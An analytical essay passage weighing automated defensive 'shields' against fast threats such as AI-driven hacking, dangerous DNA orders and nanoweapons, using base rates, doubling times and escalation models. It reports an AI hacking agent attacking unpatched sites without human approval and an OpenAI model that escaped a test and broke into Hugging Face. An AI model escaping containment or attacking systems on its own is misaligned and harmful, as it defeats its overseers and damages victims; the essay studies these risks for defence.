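In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a hacking program that Google had found on an exposed server. The program compared website software before and after each security update, worked out which flaw the update had fixed, wrote an attack, and used it on sites that had not yet updated. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*, it did this without waiting for human approval. Kelli Vanderlee, an analyst in the group, said that such agents achieve their objectives "in seconds and minutes" (Information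 Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*).

Defenders are much slower. In IT-Online's *Security teams can give AI more room to act* (2026), Sasha Slankamenac, who leads AI work at the firm Dariel, says an analyst can spend most of an hour gathering information before making a judgement. An attack that takes ten minutes would be over before that analyst could approve a response. Google, which sells automated defences, says in *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* that defending at human speed "isn't feasible".

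Patching software is a slower remedy for part of the problem, but it requires no authority to attack anyone. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said that attackers mostly go after known flaws that nobody has fixed (Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*). Jones's *Agentic AI is increasing the pressure on organizations to reduce cyber risk* cites a Verizon report that organizations had patched only 26 percent of the flaws on a US government list of those under active attack, down from 38 percent a year earlier. Attackers also now have working exploits sooner after each update, so even careful organizations have less time to install it.

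An attack by AI can also take days. Jones, who works for a security company, describes how an OpenAI model escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The model took more than 17,000 actions in under five days. A person who spent a minute judging each action would have needed about 12 days without sleep. But a defender only had to recognize the attack once, and five days is long enough for a person to disconnect a network.

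The strongest opponents of active shields accept that humans would have no time to decide, but still reject leaving the decision to machines. An essay in Nanotechnology Now (2004) called Drexler's concept "seemingly suicidal". It argued that in a war between swarms of tiny machines, nobody could verify an attack before the delay became fatal, and a mistaken response would kill millions. The writer objected to letting an AI verify the attack and launch the response just because it was faster, but was troubled at having no workable alternative.

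### How fast each threat moves

The need for speed varies a great deal between these threats. For anything that spreads by copying itself,

growth during a delay = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

Suppose a computer worm doubles the number of infected machines every minute and an epidemic doubles its cases every three days. These doubling times are invented. If a committee takes ten minutes to approve a response, there will be 1,024 times as many infected machines, but less than 0.2 percent more epidemic cases. A day's delay would add 26 percent to the epidemic cases, and a week's delay would multiply them by five. A health ministry must act within days, which leaves time for people to meet, examine samples and argue.

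The table compares the threats on the points that mattered in the older cases. The entries are rough judgements, and those for tiny machines are guesses because nobody has built such weapons.

| Threat | How fast harm unfolds | Can friendly activity identify itself? | Can testers use real attacks? | What the shield would do | Can people undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware and break-ins | Seconds to days | Partly; attackers steal or fake logins | Yes, plenty of them | Block an address, isolate a computer | Usually, within minutes |
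| Order for dangerous DNA | Weeks or more; the buyer must still make the pathogen | A buyer can prove who it is, but not what it intends | Rarely; testers can place fake orders | Hold the parcel | Yes |
| Outbreak of an engineered disease | Days to weeks | A natural outbreak may look the same | Only on natural outbreaks | Raise an alarm, trace contacts, impose quarantine | People can lift a quarantine, but not recover what it cost |
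| Tiny weaponized machines | Unknown | Perhaps, by a marker that an enemy could copy | No | Destroy the machines and perhaps whatever is near them | No |
| Hostile AI spreading between computers | Seconds for one break-in; perhaps days or weeks for the world | Hardly, if it uses stolen accounts | Partly, on incidents like the one at Hugging Face | Shut down a server or, at the extreme, the internet | Easily for a server; at great cost for the internet |

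Malware is the only one of these threats where a defense clearly has to act within seconds and can usually undo its action easily. People have weeks to act on a DNA order. Hostile AI is harder because its early steps may take seconds, while people take much longer to understand what is happening.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise that illustrates that delay. The players acted as senior American officials advising the president on a global cyberattack, and they learned only about a week later in game time that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. As an illustration that is not from the exercise, agents that doubled the number of computers they controlled every day would control 128 times as many after a week.

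The players most needed to know who was behind the attack, and a faster shield would not have identified the attacker. It could have disconnected infected computers without that information, but it could not have struck back at the attacker. So speed is a much better argument for automatic containment than for automatic retaliation.

### One million DNA orders

Laboratories buy pieces of DNA from companies that make them to order, and these companies can check each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens. Suppose, using invented figures, that customers place one million orders a year and five are from people who want to build a weapon. The check catches all five but also flags 0.1 percent of the harmless orders.

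That makes about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 200 is real. Even at Patriot's 2003 error rate of 1 in 20,500, the detector would flag about 49 harmless orders along with the five dangerous ones. Only 1 order in 200,000 is dangerous, a much lower base rate than in Iraq.

The detector would still be very useful if flagged parcels were only held until a biologist checked them. At two hours each, the checks would take one person about a year of work, and about 1,000 innocent customers would wait a few days. But if the shield destroyed the laboratory behind each alarm, a detector with the same accuracy would lead it to destroy 1,000 innocent laboratories to reach the five guilty ones.

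The firing threshold worked out earlier seems to permit the second shield. Suppose that destroying an innocent laboratory kills ten people, while destroying a guilty one prevents a pandemic that would kill a million. Destroying a laboratory would then be worthwhile whenever the chance of guilt was above 0.001 percent, and an alarm here has a 0.5 percent chance of being right. If a threat is terrible enough, this calculation will always make the harm from a wrong attack look small by comparison.

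The calculation is wrong because it ignores the option to wait. While the parcel is on the shelf, checking for a few more days does almost no harm, so the probability of danger needed to justify destroying it rises to nearly 100 percent. Checking also removes most false alarms. If the biologist clears 99 in 100 harmless orders and never clears a dangerous one, 15 suspicious orders remain, and five of them are dangerous. A one-in-three chance of danger is a good reason to send an inspector.

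The example assumes there is a parcel to hold. The Foresight Institute expects that people may soon be able to afford to print dangerous proteins or cells at home. A shield would then have to watch homes and laboratories, and it would lose the cheap, reversible option of holding a parcel. A patient attacker could also split one order among several companies so no single piece looked dangerous. With only five real cases a year, a company that caught four would probably never learn that it had missed one.

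### Where the old cases mislead

Missiles are rare physical objects, and nobody sends a ballistic missile towards a city for an innocent private reason, so a defender who identifies one knows nearly enough to treat it as hostile. Nuclear weapons are similarly easy to recognize. The Foresight Institute points out that the average person has no need to trade uranium or do anything that looks like a nuclear test, so monitoring for these hardly intrudes on private life. By contrast, ordinary laboratories and criminals use the same general-purpose equipment to make DNA, so detecting misuse would take what the institute calls "almost unimaginable surveillance levels".

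In air defence, IFF is used to tell whose aircraft it is. A shield that monitored laboratories would also need information about people's intentions, which no transponder can provide. In 2015 the US Army's Dugway Proving Ground accidentally sent live anthrax spores to laboratories in eight states. The sender was friendly and could have proved it, but the parcels were dangerous. In 2011, two laboratories studying bird flu identified a variant that could pass through the air between ferrets. Such research is meant to prevent pandemics, but an outside observer might easily have mistaken it for work on a weapon.

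Identity markers can also help an enemy who copies them. In *Immune Machines*, Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit (1991) imagined medical machines in the bloodstream that would display molecules the body already accepts, so that white blood cells would leave them alone. A hostile machine could display the same molecules. Cancer cells sometimes pass for healthy ones, as Foresight Institute's *Nanomedicine* explains. Hackers whom Google links to North Korea used a similar disguise, naming their access credentials after Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

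A shield that watched ordinary people would also need limits on what it revealed about them. One proposal copies the bomb-sniffing dog, which signals that a bag contains explosives but reveals nothing else about its contents. In principle, encrypted sensors could work the same way and reveal data only under agreed conditions. The US National Security Agency had a prototype, ThinThread, that would have decrypted a person's data only if a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it and eventually replaced it with a system without those protections. Outsiders would also struggle to verify that encrypted sensors revealed nothing beyond what was agreed.

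An automatic shield against hackers is easier to build than the missile cases suggest. Hackers attack large organizations constantly, so defenders can test a detector on many real attacks, which Patriot's programmers could not do. If a program isolates a computer by mistake, the computer can be reconnected within the hour, whereas the mistaken Patriot launch killed the Tornado's crew. Critics who oppose all automatic defence because of Patriot give these differences too little weight.

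### Provoking the shield

An enemy can use a shield that acts by itself to attack someone else. Suppose an attacker orders a dangerous DNA sequence in a rival laboratory's name. If the shield only holds parcels, the rival can clear up the mistake with some phone calls, but if it destroys laboratories, the attacker has destroyed the rival's. Similarly, a hacker could make malicious traffic appear to come from a hospital so that other organizations' defences cut the hospital off.

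Better accuracy won't solve this problem, because the shield would be responding correctly to false evidence. Programmers who work with blockchains (ledgers that many computers maintain together) call it the "oracle problem". A contract that runs automatically can follow its rules and still produce the wrong result if someone feeds it false facts about the outside world. Checking against a second sensor helps only if the attacker can't deceive that one too.

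An attacker can also overwhelm the people who check what the shield flags. If the biologist in the DNA example receives 10,000 suspicious orders instead of 1,000, the checks take ten working years. The company then has to delay everyone for months or let some orders through unchecked, and the attacker's real order may be among them.

An enemy gains more by provoking a shield if the shield's response harms innocent people. So designers should ask what an enemy would gain by triggering each action. An enemy would usually gain little by making a shield block traffic into its own network. He would gain much more by making it strike back at the computers an attack came from, because hackers often work through machines belonging to other victims. If Hugging Face had used a shield that struck back when it was attacked in July, the shield might have damaged the systems of a company that had not ordered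 the attack.

### Chain reactions between shields

When two automatic defences can affect each other, one false alarm may cause many actions. Suppose that each action by one system provokes, on average, g actions by the other. The expected total, starting from a single action, is

1 + g + g² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − g), if g is less than 1

If g is 0.5, one mistaken action leads to two actions in total, and if g is 0.9, it leads to ten. If g is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until someone intervenes or a system has no actions left to take. People can also react like this, as when an American pilot attacked a Patriot radar that had mistakenly tracked him in 2003. But people are slowed by having to reload, call headquarters and sleep, while two programs that each respond within a second could exchange 60 responses in a minute.

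The size of g depends mostly on how an action looks to the other side. When a company isolates its own laptop, nobody outside notices, so g is close to zero. But breaking into a foreign server to stop an attack looks exactly like an attack to the server's defences.

This makes the mutual suspicion that the Foresight Institute recommends risky. Its shields would watch each other, and if one went rogue, the rest would combine to shut it down. That is a sensible check on a corrupt shield, but a shield that wrongly classified another as rogue would be required to attack it, and the others could take that attack as evidence that the attacker had gone rogue.

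Building a shield could start a conflict. Drexler warned that balance does not ensure stability, since two gunmen with weapons drawn are evenly matched but each still gains by shooting first. A country that expects its rival to finish a shield first has a similar reason to act early. The Foresight Institute says it has "no simple answer" to this problem. It also greatly fears that an active shield could amount to a permanent military takeover.

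The high-altitude nuclear explosion that Vermeer considered shows how a response to AI could set off a much older system. If it happened over Russia while Perimeter was switched on, it would produce a flash and possibly a loss of communications, two of the signs that Perimeter's sensors are supposed to look for. A rule that also required ground shock would probably stop the sequence, as would a cautious officer in the bunker. Neither safeguard would help if leaders who were still alive took the explosion for the start of an attack, as they reasonably might.

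### Authority graded by what people can undo

Defenders of AI shields can accept most of these objections and still argue for giving software partial authority. Slankamenac, the AI specialist at Dariel, proposes basing that authority on the consequences of each action. Software may gather evidence or isolate one laptop with little or no approval, but it has less authority over actions that are harder to reverse, have wider effects or change who has access to what. Some actions need a person's approval, and the software may never take others. Managers decide in advance which work the organization must not interrupt. They might accept that one or two percent of automatic actions will be mistakes that somebody has to reverse by hand.

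This is a good rule for a company's own network because it allows a fast response where the attack is fastest and keeps people in charge of the actions that could cause the most harm. It also addresses the worry of Hossein Jazi, a researcher at the security company Fortinet, who said in ETN's *Tietoturva ei enää ehdi odottaa ihmistä* that people may not have time to react. The article also warned that automatic countermeasures must not do more damage than the attack itself.

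The rule is harder to apply outside the company. Managers who accept a two percent error rate accept it for their own staff, who can phone the help desk. If a shield held DNA orders or disconnected other people's servers, its mistakes would affect strangers, who would need a way to complain and someone with the authority to fix them quickly.

Reversibility also depends on circumstances. Isolating a laptop is harmless if it belongs to a salesman but may be deadly if it controls a patient's ventilator. And if a faulty update made a shield isolate 50,000 computers at once, each action would be easy to undo, but the company might be unable to operate for days while its staff undid them all. A limit on the number of actions an hour would help, but an attacker who knew the limit would also know how many machines he had to infect to get past the shield.

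Grading helps least when an attack is fast and the only effective response is permanent. Malware rarely puts defenders in that position, but tiny weaponized machines or a hostile AI that had already spread widely might. The rule would then deny the shield authority to act on its own exactly when advocates say the shield is most needed. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely such attacks are compared with false alarms, and there is no record of real attacks from which to judge.

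Preventing an attack is easier than stopping one. Drexler suggested letting researchers work with replicators only inside sealed laboratories the size of a thumb. If sensors detected any attempt to open one, a tiny charge would burn up the contents in a fraction of a second. The laboratory would do this without human approval, but hardly anyone would object, because its workspace would be no wider than a human hair. It would offer no protection against someone who built a replicator outside such a laboratory.
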